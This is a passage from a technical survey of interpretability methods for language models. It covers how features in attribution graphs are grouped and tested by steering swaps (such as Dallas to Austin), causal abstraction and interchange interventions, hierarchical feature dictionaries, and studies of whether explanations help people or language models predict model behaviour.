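| 1 | Dictionary | Peaks on one particular word | The same single peak token on at least 80% of probes |
| 2 | Say X | Peaks on words like "is" or "the" near a target word | Much higher peak on function words than on content words, in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | Active across much of the prompt | Concentration below 0.45 |
| 4 | Concept | Peaks on several related words | Most of the remaining features |

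A feature that peaks only on "iPhone" gets the dictionary role, while one that responds to "Edward", "Hopper" and words about paintings gets the concept role. To name a "say X" feature, the software searches up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word, using a fixed list of 87 English function words. This gave incoherent results on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

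An analyst who disagrees with a group can trace each assignment to a threshold and change that threshold. The thresholds came from trial and error on a few circuits, but the assignments are not very sensitive to them. Moving any one of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The choice of four roles is harder to defend. Three statistical methods for finding clusters in the signatures gave 8, 10 and 13 clusters, and Birardi and Paulo accept that their roles are a coarse version of a finer structure.

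Because a feature's name decides its group, a misnamed feature ends up in the wrong group. The name also depends on the prompt. The graphs for the Dallas and Oakland questions share 148 grouped features, of which 119 stayed in the same group. Of the 29 that moved, fifteen went from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento" and four went from "Texas" to "California". A feature that is grouped under Texas on one prompt and California on another presumably represents something more general, such as a US state. Neither name would describe it well on a third prompt, even though each may be good enough for its own prompt.

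### Hand-made and automatic groups for Dallas

Probe prompting kept 458 features from the Dallas graph, which form eight groups averaging about 57 features each. The hand-made version has 21 features in five groups, or about four per group. The eight probe-prompting groups seem to be a selection from a larger set, since Birardi and Paulo write in their glossary that a graph typically yields 30 to 50 named groups.

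The automatic version has higher completeness and replacement scores, but these scores don't measure the quality of the grouping, because they depend only on which features are included. Randomly shuffling the 458 features among the eight groups would leave both scores unchanged.

Birardi and Paulo therefore test the groups by swapping one answer for another. To swap Ohio for Texas, they ask the question about Cleveland, suppress the Ohio groups, amplify the Texas groups, and check whether the model names Austin. The graph was built with attention patterns frozen, but they let these patterns change during the test, so the result shows how the original model responds.

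With Austin as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of the other 49 states and the hand-made ones for 38. But each state got seven attempts, one for each combination of the city, state and capital groups, with a search for the best strength. Single attempts succeeded much less often, 30% of the time with the automatic groups and 26% with the hand-made ones.

The hand-made groups did this by amplifying an average of four features per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups, and they worked at lower strengths. But they supplied only the Texas features to amplify in each swap. The features to suppress always came from the automatic method, because nobody had grouped the other 49 graphs by hand.

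One control used the hand-picked features with their group names shuffled, according to the appendix, although the main text calls it random. It succeeded for none of the 49 states, so useful features aren't enough if the analyst assigns them to the wrong groups. In another control, the researchers ignored the groups and amplified the most influential features in the Dallas graph together. The best version, with 100 features, succeeded for six states.

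### Matched controls and weaker results

For a broader test, Birardi and Paulo ran swaps on questions about states, books, products and paintings. They compared the groups with random sets of features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number of features in each layer. Without this matching, the groups might outperform the random sets only because they contained more features or features in more influential layers.

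The table shows how often the model gave the new answer. Each domain has three kinds of group, such as character, book and author.

| Domain | All three groups, default strength | Best single combination for the domain | Best combination and strength for each swap | Random features, best of several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
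| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Success depends largely on which groups are steered. With books, steering the book and author groups worked for 66.7% of swaps, but also steering the character group reduced this to 5.6%. The researchers suggest that the character features represent what the model has read and interfere with the new answer. Steering all three groups can therefore fail even when they are well labelled.

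The random features also got several attempts, with three sets per swap and the same search over strengths, so repeated attempts can't explain a gap as large as 72.8% to 0.7%. But the repeated attempts do make the groups look more reliable than they would be for someone who had to choose a setting in advance.

The criterion for success is also generous, since a swap counts as successful if any substantial word of the new answer appears in the continuation. One swap from a Seurat painting to a Monet counted even though Seurat's first name, "Georges", remained far more likely than Monet's, "Claude", for most of the continuation.

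Paintings did worst, partly, it seems, because the model had to give the painter's first name, and names like Claude or Pablo have many associations outside painting. The painter and first-name groups also overlapped, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs were error nodes. On 56 painting swaps, the groups scored 16.1% and the most influential features scored 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four domains involve recalling facts in two steps, so nobody knows how the method would do on refusals or long arguments.

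The random features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of swaps, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled groups. Almost any strong disturbance can stop the model from saying "Columbus", but very few will make it say "Austin" instead. If suppressing a group makes the answer disappear, this is therefore weak evidence about what the group represents, unless the answer remains when a matched random set is suppressed.

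### What a successful swap proves

If amplifying a "Texas" group makes the model answer "Austin" and amplifying random features doesn't, the group can push the model towards Texas. Birardi and Paulo don't claim that a successful swap fully identifies the model's mechanism, and such a swap leaves several questions about the grouping open.

A successful swap doesn't show that every feature in the group belongs there. The hand-made groups of four features did about as well as the automatic groups of 97. Many of the 97 may therefore contribute nothing. But an analyst can't simply keep the most influential few. Swaps towards Facebook's founder always failed with the ten most influential features and succeeded only with the full set of 67.

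A swap also can't show where one group ends and the next begins. For states, the best single combination amplified the state and capital groups by the same factor. If an analyst moved a feature from the "Texas" group to the "Austin" group, the software would still steer the same features by the same amount and get the same result, but the diagram would be a different account of how the model got from the state to its capital.

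Other selections of features can also pass. In an earlier version of the Dallas test, Birardi and Paulo took the 200 most influential features and kept their automatic group names so that the researchers could try the same seven combinations. This succeeded for 82% of the states, the same rate as with the full automatic groups. When they ignored the names and amplified all 200 features at once, they succeeded for 2%. Much of the names' value in this test came from helping the researchers choose which features to leave out.

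Failed swaps can reveal more about a group than successful ones. When the researchers replaced the Windows company group with the one for Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the model produced the product name "Rift" instead of the founder's name. The group evidently represented the product more than the company. Replacing the Vermont group with the "Kansas" group produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka, which suggests that the "Kansas" group represented Kansas cities in general.

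To choose between two groupings, an analyst needs an experiment that distinguishes them. With separate groups for Dallas and Texas, the analyst can predict what happens when only the Texas features are replaced, as when Lindsey and colleagues swapped in California features. A merged "Dallas Texas" group doesn't allow this prediction, so separate groups are better for studying whether the model reasons in two steps.

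## Describing a circuit at several levels of detail

Whether to put Dallas and Texas in one group or two depends on the level of detail. A coarse description of a circuit can be correct despite leaving out a great deal. It can also be wrong about how the model reaches its answer, even if it gives the right answer on every prompt.

### When a simpler description is correct

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an exact condition for when a simpler description is true of a neural network. It relies on interventions, which set part of a system to a chosen value. The description is a causal abstraction of the network if these two procedures always give the same result:

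- intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the terms of the description
- translate the intervention into those terms, apply it to the description, and work out the result there.

In symbols, the condition is

τ(Solve(L with i)) = Solve(H with ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the high-level description, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the description. Solve gives the values that result, and τ translates the network's values into those of the description.

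The translation depends on an alignment, which assigns each part of the network to at most one high-level variable and states which values correspond. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment combines three operations, each of which resembles something analysts do to a graph:

- removing variables, as in pruning
- merging several variables into one, as in grouping features into a supernode
- merging several values of a variable, as when a label treats many strengths of activity as simply "Texas".

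When Geiger and colleagues remove a variable, they connect its inputs directly to whatever it affected, which preserves its effect. Pruning an attribution graph instead turns the effect of each removed node into unexplained error.

A simplification can be exact, as with a small network that finds the larger of two numbers. Given 7 and 4, its three hidden units take the values 3, 0 and 11, and it outputs half their sum, 7. The three operations reduce this to a rule that is easy to follow: output the first number if it is at least as large as the second, and otherwise output the second.

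### A sum of three numbers

A description can give correct outputs and still fail the condition. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose that one part of the network, h₁, holds x + y, another part, h₂, holds z, and the output is h₁ + h₂. In one description, the network adds x and y first and then z. In another, it adds y and z first and then x. Both give the right sum for every input, so testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them.

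In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but replaces part of its activity with the values that part has on another input. For example, the original input might be (1, 2, 3) and the other input (4, 5, 7).

In the correct description, the intermediate sum x + y changes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. In the wrong description, y + z changes from 5 to 12, so the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. The table compares these predictions with the network's actual outputs and covers every part of the network that might hold y + z.

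| Description | Part replaced | Predicted output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y first | h₁ | 12 | 12 |
| y + z first | h₁ | 13 | 12 |
| y + z first | h₂ | 13 | 10 |
| y + z first | h₁ and h₂ | 13 | 16 |

The wrong description fails wherever the researcher looks for y + z, but a single test can mislead. If the other input had been (4, 5, 6), the wrong description would also have predicted 12, so replacing h₁ would have seemed to confirm it.

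Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the description's prediction matches the network's output. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and all pairs of inputs are equally likely, the correct description scores 100%. The wrong one scores 6.7% when aligned with h₁ and 10% with either alternative. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a score of 100% means the description is an exact abstraction, and a lower score measures how closely it approximates one.

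A real network may not always add the numbers in the same order. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trains GPT-2 small to add three numbers and considers five possible states for a layer: it has added nothing yet, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. The paper uses this task to show the problems with descriptions that are only partly faithful.

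The score for an approximate description also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. Geiger and colleagues discuss a model of addition that handles only multiples of ten. If it rounds both numbers down, it turns 36 + 59 into 30 + 50 = 80, whereas the true sum rounds down to 90. This error of 10 occurs whenever the last digits add up to at least 10, which is true of 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error across all pairs is 4.5. If the test set contained only multiples of ten, the error would be zero.

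Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas circuit resembles an interchange intervention, but is less strict. A strict version would give the California features exactly the activity they have on the Oakland prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to raise added features well above their typical activity. They also often had to set features to negative values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough to change the output. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that the diagram is an exact abstraction.

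### Why single features are too narrow

Ideally, an analyst could use the dictionary's features as the high-level variables, with one feature for each concept. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features from larger dictionaries tended to be narrower.

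In feature splitting, a dictionary represents one concept with many specific features. Each feature may make sense alone, such as one for a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next, but together they make prompts hard to compare. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but capture less of the model's computation.

Splitting can also make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs of a model rhyming with "bent". Some features promote words ending in "-ent", but others promote "-nt", "-en" or even "-es". Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder split one rule into pieces.

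A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Suppose an analyst compares a graph for a question about Chicago with one for a question about New York. The "US city" feature appears only in the Chicago graph, so the analyst might conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a US city, even though the New York feature may also carry that information.

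Researchers fix some of this by grouping features into supernodes by hand, but usually for one prompt at a time. A causal abstraction of the model needs an alignment that stays fixed across inputs. This suggests using a single variable, "state", that takes the value Texas on one prompt and California on another, instead of a separate group for each as in the usual diagram.

### Proposals for a hierarchy

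Ameisen and colleagues expect that a solution will need features at several levels of generality, so an analyst can choose the level that suits the question. They point to Matryoshka autoencoders and meta-autoencoders as existing ideas.

**Matryoshka autoencoders**, named after Russian nesting dolls, contain dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next. In training, the first thousand features might have to rebuild the model's activity by themselves, then the first four thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes the earliest features to stay general. It should also reduce absorption, because a general feature for US cities can't leave out New York if the smallest dictionary has no separate New York feature to cover it.

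**Meta-autoencoders** start from a dictionary of features that has already been trained. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern it adds to the model's activity. A second autoencoder learns to rebuild these directions from a smaller set of components. A feature for Einstein, for example, might break down into components for physics, Germany and fame. Features that share a component can then be grouped together, even if they are never active on the same prompt.

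Both methods build their levels by training for accurate reconstruction. Accurate reconstruction does not show whether changing a general feature has the effect implied by its place in the hierarchy, so the upper level needs a separate intervention test. For "during", an analyst could switch on the general feature in new sentences and see whether the model produces the word in all of them. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still listed as an open question whether Matryoshka training would make transcoders' features and graphs more interpretable.

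**Hierarchical attribution graphs** group the nodes of a graph and leave the dictionary unchanged. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) merges nodes into groups, then merges those groups into larger ones. A second neural network scores how likely each group is to belong to the circuit, starting with the largest groups, and the search continues inside the high-scoring ones.

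The groups come from spectral clustering, as in *ADAG*, but the clustering uses the connections between nodes instead of the similarity of their inputs and effects, so strongly connected nodes tend to end up together. This may suit a search, but it is probably a poor way to make a readable diagram, because it will tend to merge Dallas features with the Texas features they activate.

Uddin and colleagues test the final circuit by removing its features one at a time and by running it without the rest of the model. They describe no intervention on the coarse groups, so these help the search but are untested as an account of the model. The final circuits are also large. For addition with remainders in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they report a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 edges that preserves 82% of the model's accuracy. They concede that a circuit of this size may be too much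 for a person to interpret.

The paper's figures need independent confirmation. It reports that the hierarchy saves time, but in its results a run without the hierarchy took only 0.3 times as long as one with it. It also reports that an exhaustive search found a 47-node circuit in four hours, although those 47 nodes alone have about 140 trillion possible subsets.

### From one run to a general algorithm

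Even a perfect hierarchy for one graph describes only one run of the model. To learn how the model does something in general, an analyst has to combine many runs or find a description that doesn't depend on the prompt. Researchers at the company Goodfire ran into this problem with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 11. Lindsey and colleagues report that some features in the graph were active only for years ending near 11, while others promoted large numbers whatever the year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. A graph for 1785 might contain quite different features, so an analyst would need a family of graphs to see the general method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest automating this by merging graphs, but list how to do it as an open question.

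Global weights avoid the need to choose prompts. A feature writes a fixed pattern to the residual stream, and a later feature reads a fixed pattern from it. The overlap between the two is the virtual weight:

V(i→j) = (sum of the patterns that i writes before j reads) · (the pattern that j reads).

The dot is the inner product, which is large when the patterns are similar. If features i and j are active at the same token position, the direct effect of i on j is the activity of i times V(i→j), and V is the same on every prompt. An analyst could in principle list all the virtual weights to get a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model.

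The difficulty is that millions of features share one residual stream, so their patterns overlap even when the features are unrelated. Because of this interference, two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that never affects the model. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They also checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens and found that a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together.

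Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[a(i) × a(j)] / E[a(j)],

where a(i) and a(j) are the two features' activities and E is the average over many tokens. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose a target has activity 0, 4, 0 and 6 on four tokens, and a source with a virtual weight of 0.5 has activity 0, 3, 1 and 2. The average product is 6 and the target's average activity is 2.5, so the corrected weight is 0.5 × 6 / 2.5 = 1.2. Another source has a virtual weight of 2 but is active only on the first token, when the target is off. Its corrected weight is 0. The stronger connection on paper drops out, and the weaker one remains.

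For the game feature, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it has three drawbacks:

- **It can exaggerate weak connections.** Some extremely small virtual weights get high corrected values because the two features are so often active together. The ranking then reflects what tends to occur together in text as well as how the model is wired.
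- **It hides suppression.** If one feature reliably keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is 0. The connection that stops a "can't answer" feature when the model recognises a name could vanish in this way.
- **It leaves out attention.** The formula covers only direct effects at one token position. In the saved Gemma graph for the Dallas question, the Texas features are active at "Dallas" but the answer comes at the end of the sentence, so the information has to travel through attention. The corrected weights would miss that step.

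Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they restricted the domain. For addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they kept only features that were active on at least ten of their 10,000 problems, and most connections between these features made sense. Features for numbers ending in 5, for example, received input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The resulting diagram is closer to a general algorithm than the graph for 36 + 59 because it covers sums the analyst never traced. It is also harder to take in. The equivalent diagram for their 18-layer model has 2,931 features. The Haiku diagram also describes the replacement model, which may add numbers differently from Haiku itself.

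### Counting small patterns

Another way to compare many graphs is to ignore what the features mean and count small patterns of connections, called motifs. Biologists have long done this with gene networks. One motif is the feed-forward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third. The Dallas graph contains this motif, since Dallas features promote "Austin" both directly and through Texas features.

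Software counts how often each pattern occurs and compares the counts with those in random graphs that have the same number of connections at each node. The random graphs must also preserve the order of the layers, because features can only affect later features. Otherwise, the absence of circular paths would wrongly appear to be a discovery.

Motif counts don't use labels, so errors in labels don't affect them, and they can be used to compare graphs that have no features in common. But they omit most of what a reader wants to know: a graph for a question about capitals and one for a refusal could have identical counts. Finding many feed-forward loops would also not be surprising, because every later layer can read what a feature writes to the residual stream. If one feature affects a second and the second affects a third, the first will often affect the third directly too.

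A count also has no high-level variable to intervene on, so the test for causal abstraction doesn't apply to it. Its most plausible use is to pick out unusual graphs for an analyst to read.

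## How to test whether a reader has understood

An intervention test can show that a description of a circuit is correct, but not that someone who reads the description understands the circuit. A reader of the Dallas diagram might feel that it makes sense and be able to repeat that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They might still be unable to predict anything from it, such as what the model will do when someone suppresses its Texas features.

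### Feeling and retelling

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a can opener and a zip. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items.

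This overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports an estimate of its size from the original data of about half a standard deviation. The illusion is larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), adults usually notice it only when they have to explain something.

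Readers of circuit diagrams could easily make the same mistake. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists causes of the illusion from earlier research, and two of them fit these diagrams well. First, people who can name the main parts of a system, as a supernode diagram lets them do, tend to assume they know how it works, even if they know little about what happens inside the parts. Second, people find it hard to tell what a complete explanation of a complex system would look like, and it is not obvious when the analysis of an attribution graph is finished.

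Experienced analysts may still overestimate how well they understand a circuit. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday devices. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that the illusion may affect scientists too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily look up. This may affect analysts who use a graph viewer, where every label is one click away.

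Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with explanations of an AI system, using 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants played private lenders and saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and shading that showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the prediction. They felt they understood less after the researchers examined their understanding. The shading divided each prediction into contributions that add up, much as an attribution graph divides a node's input. Such sums can hide how the inputs interact.

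A drop in ratings is only a rough measure of the illusion. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. Someone who fails to explain a zip may just become more modest in general. To find out what a person knows about a particular circuit, a researcher needs questions with right and wrong answers.

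Asking readers to retell the explanation is only slightly better than asking for a rating. Someone who has just read a diagram can recite its labels in order, whereas Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to work out a mechanism from what they already knew. A reader can also confuse what a part does with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks how it works, but wants instructions rather than an account of radio waves. Similarly, an analyst who has seen that amplifying the Texas group produces "Austin" knows how to operate the group, and may mistake this for knowing how the model finds its answer.

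### Measuring prediction

The usual test of prediction measures simulatability, which is the difference that an explanation makes to how well people predict a model's behaviour:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If people predict 70 of 100 answers correctly with a diagram and 66 without it, the diagram's simulatability is the difference, 0.04. Subtracting the baseline avoids crediting the diagram with what people already knew. Some researchers use "simulatability" to mean the accuracy with the diagram, here 0.70, so a high published score may mean little without a baseline.

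Researchers can ask for three kinds of prediction, and they differ in how easily someone could succeed without an explanation.

| What the reader predicts | Dallas example | How to answer without the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The output on the same prompt | What does the model say is the capital of the state containing Dallas? | Know that it is Austin |
| The output on an altered prompt | What does it say if the prompt names Oakland instead? | Know the capital of California |
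| The output after an intervention inside the model | What does it say about Dallas if someone suppresses the Texas features? | Guess how the model works |

The most direct test of whether a reader has understood a circuit is to ask what happens when one of the model's internal parts changes, because a circuit is a claim about those parts. Asking for a prediction on the same prompt barely tests understanding, because the answer is one of the graph's nodes. Altered prompts are better, but they can't distinguish a model that has memorised every city with its state capital from one that works out the state first. Those two models would behave differently if someone suppressed the Texas features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats predicting the effects of interventions as the aim of circuit discovery. It also proposes checking whether a graph improves these predictions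 beyond what descriptions of the separate features already allow.

A reader may wrongly predict the effect of steering because they misread the graph or because the graph misdescribes the original model. To separate these causes, researchers could run the same intervention on both the original model and the replacement model, and score each prediction against both. If a reader's predictions match the replacement model but not the original, the reader has understood the graph, and the graph is wrong about the original model.

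### What people have been able to predict

Early simulatability studies used small models that a person could work through by hand. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues tested people on decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They found that some kinds of complexity hurt performance more than others, and the pattern was similar across three tasks and two subject areas.

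In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal studied models that people can't work through by hand. They compared how well people predicted the models' outputs with and without five kinds of explanation, on text and tables of data. Only two kinds clearly improved predictions, each in one setting. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a similar result for decision-making tasks, which is another reason not to rely on analysts' own impressions of an interface.

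In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth studied the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation in view. The follow-ups changed the original question in seven ways, with 100 questions for each.

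| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added relevant facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Replaced a key term | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reversed an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
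| All questions | 0.614 | 0.634 |

The explanations gave a simulatability of 0.02, meaning people made about 14 more correct predictions in 700. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than 40% of the time. Yet people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Hong and Roth found that people did worse than chance on follow-up questions that reversed an assumption, whether or not they had seen the explanation. The explanations often didn't address the condition that had changed, so participants had no rule to apply. Circuit readers could have the same difficulty, because a graph describes what the model does on one prompt, and a question about an intervention is about what happens under different conditions.

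Explanations sometimes made participants' predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how a persuasive detail that is irrelevant to the model's answer can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

### Replacing people with language models

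Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models make the predictions. Hong and Roth used both people and model judges, and the explanations helped the judges much more than they helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 0.3 for the weaker of two judges and 0.15 for the stronger. On the questions that people also answered, a judge gave the same yes/no prediction as a person only about 60% of the time.

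The gains aren't directly comparable, because the judges' averages also cover explanations by two other models. The judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, and on one type of question the weaker judge scored 0.405 without explanations, which is worse than guessing. Part of the judges' improvement may therefore have come from answering more often. But someone who had tested only the judges would have concluded that the explanations were very useful.

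A model may also ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had language models predict the output of text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. One classifier inferred people's occupations from their biographies, and others judged film reviews or identified emotions. Some of the language models received explanations of the classifier, while others received only a description of the task and the category names.

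The researchers chose the test texts so that each classifier was right on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct category would therefore score 0.5. Without any explanation or example, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a simulator has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct answer:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

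The simulators had no information about the classifier, so they presumably found the same texts misleading. Adding explanations changed few predictions, with small gains for three of the four simulators and a loss for the fourth.

The content of an explanation mattered little. When the classifier had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as a concept that counted against being a dentist. Both methods led to an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the simulator couldn't easily solve the task on its own.

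If the category names are hidden, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1", it can still solve the task on its own once an explanation reveals what the numbers mean. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only matched each number to its real name, for example by linking Class 0 with "surgeon". This explanation contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every genuine concept explanation.

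Poché and colleagues leave open the possibility that some simulators use explanations. They tested models of up to 15 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models might make better use of explanations. But stronger models would also know more about the task and need the explanations less.

These results are a serious problem for testing the Dallas graph with language models instead of people. A simulator given the sentence "the researchers replaced Texas features with California features" can guess "Sacramento" from the wording. The experiment may also be in its training data, since this is one of the best-known circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that models asked to explain well-known circuits may recall published findings instead of deriving them.

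Language models could still help researchers prepare a human study by simulating readers. If a simulated reader can predict the result of an intervention without seeing the graph, people can probably guess it too, and researchers should drop the question that asks for it. But a simulated reader's score with the graph is not evidence about whether a person would understand the graph.

### A test on the Dallas graph

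No published study appears to have given people a circuit or attribution graph and scored their predictions of what the model would do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends the familiar method of showing people explanations of a model's mechanisms and comparing their predictions with those of people who had no explanation.

Some existing studies come close to testing readers' understanding. In *DifFRACT*, a study of an image model, annotators labelled images produced by interventions whose effects a graph had predicted, without knowing which intervention had produced each image. Their labels for the 4,099 pairs of images help test the graph's predictions, but the annotators never saw the graph or predicted anything themselves. In *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), people rated their understanding of an algorithm's decisions higher when they used an interactive causal graph than when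 they used another interface. Those ratings could reflect the same overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil found.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on Gemma-2-2B, because its Dallas graph is public and anyone can steer the model.

1. **Recruit and train.** Find people who know roughly how language models work but have not read about the Dallas circuit. Teach them to read attribution graphs using an unrelated prompt.
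2. **Assign the material at random.** Everyone sees the prompt and the model's answer. One group also gets the full pruned graph in the viewer, with feature labels and text examples but no supernodes. Another gets the supernode diagram, another gets a written summary of about 150 words, and the last gets nothing more.
3. **Allow one hour.** Participants then rate their understanding from one to seven and write down how the model reached its answer.
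4. **Ask 24 questions.** Twelve concern altered prompts and twelve concern steering. Participants keep their material on the screen, so that the test doesn't depend on memory, and give their confidence with each answer.
5. **Ask for a second rating.** If ratings fall, participants had probably overestimated their understanding.

Half of the altered prompts should be ones that Gemma gets wrong, so that someone who simply names the right capital would score 50% on them. This follows Poché and colleagues' advice to include many of a model's errors.

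The steering questions should also cover results that participants couldn't guess from common sense. The effect of swapping California for Texas is too easy to predict. A better question is whether "Austin" remains the most likely answer when researchers suppress only the Texas features, since that depends on how much the direct path from Dallas contributes. Another is what the model outputs when they suppress only the "capital" features. Researchers could also ask about suppressing a random set of features, to see whether participants expect a specific effect when there is only general disruption. They should run all the experiments beforehand and use settings that nobody has published.

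Suppose people with no material answer five of the 12 steering questions correctly and people with the supernode diagram answer eight. The diagram's simulatability for steering is then 8/12 − 5/12 = 0.25. The table lists the results that would count against each form of explanation.

| Material | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Full pruned graph | After an hour, people predict no better than with nothing, or worse than with the diagram |
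| Supernode diagram | People predict no better than with the summary, or are confidently wrong about paths that the diagram leaves out |
| Written summary | People do well on altered prompts but no better than with nothing on steering |
| Nothing | People do about as well as the other groups, which would suggest that the questions are too easy or that none of the material helps |

Researchers should register these outcomes before collecting data. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration as a way for scientists to discover that they understand less than they thought. Without preregistration, a team that had spent months on a graph viewer could easily find a reason to dismiss a poor result for the full graph.

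A fifth group could receive the supernode labels without the arrows. If they did as well as the people given the whole diagram, the arrows would have added nothing, and the diagram would be useful only as a list of concepts. One *DifFRACT* experiment gives some reason to suspect that the arrows add little. Steering with features chosen from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images, compared with 76.7% for features chosen only because they were active together.

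Gaviria and Corredor calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation requires 64 participants per group. The experiment's five groups would therefore need 320 people, probably far more than the number of experienced circuit analysts in the world. Trained beginners are easier to find, but they might fail with a full graph that an expert could use. Researchers could instead run a smaller study with experts, in which each person reads several graphs in different forms. The graphs would have to be new, because most experts already know how the Dallas experiment turned out.

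### Predicting without understanding

People can predict a model correctly without understanding it, which is an objection to all these tests. They may already know the answer, have memorised earlier results, or rely on a false explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Hong and Roth say that even explanations that improve people's predictions can fail to match the model's actual process.

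The comparison group controls for prior knowledge, at least on average, and unpublished interventions prevent people from relying on memorised results. Interventions also help to expose false explanations that predict every output correctly, as with the network that adds three numbers.

Simple rules are harder to exclude. A participant might notice that switching on a state's features usually produces its capital, and predict most swaps from that alone. The rule would fail when the steering is too weak to overcome the original answer, and for feature groups such as Birardi and Paulo's "Kansas", which didn't produce the state's capital. Researchers can include such cases in the test, but a participant could always find a better rule. A rule that predicts enough different interventions is hard to distinguish from an understanding of the mechanism.

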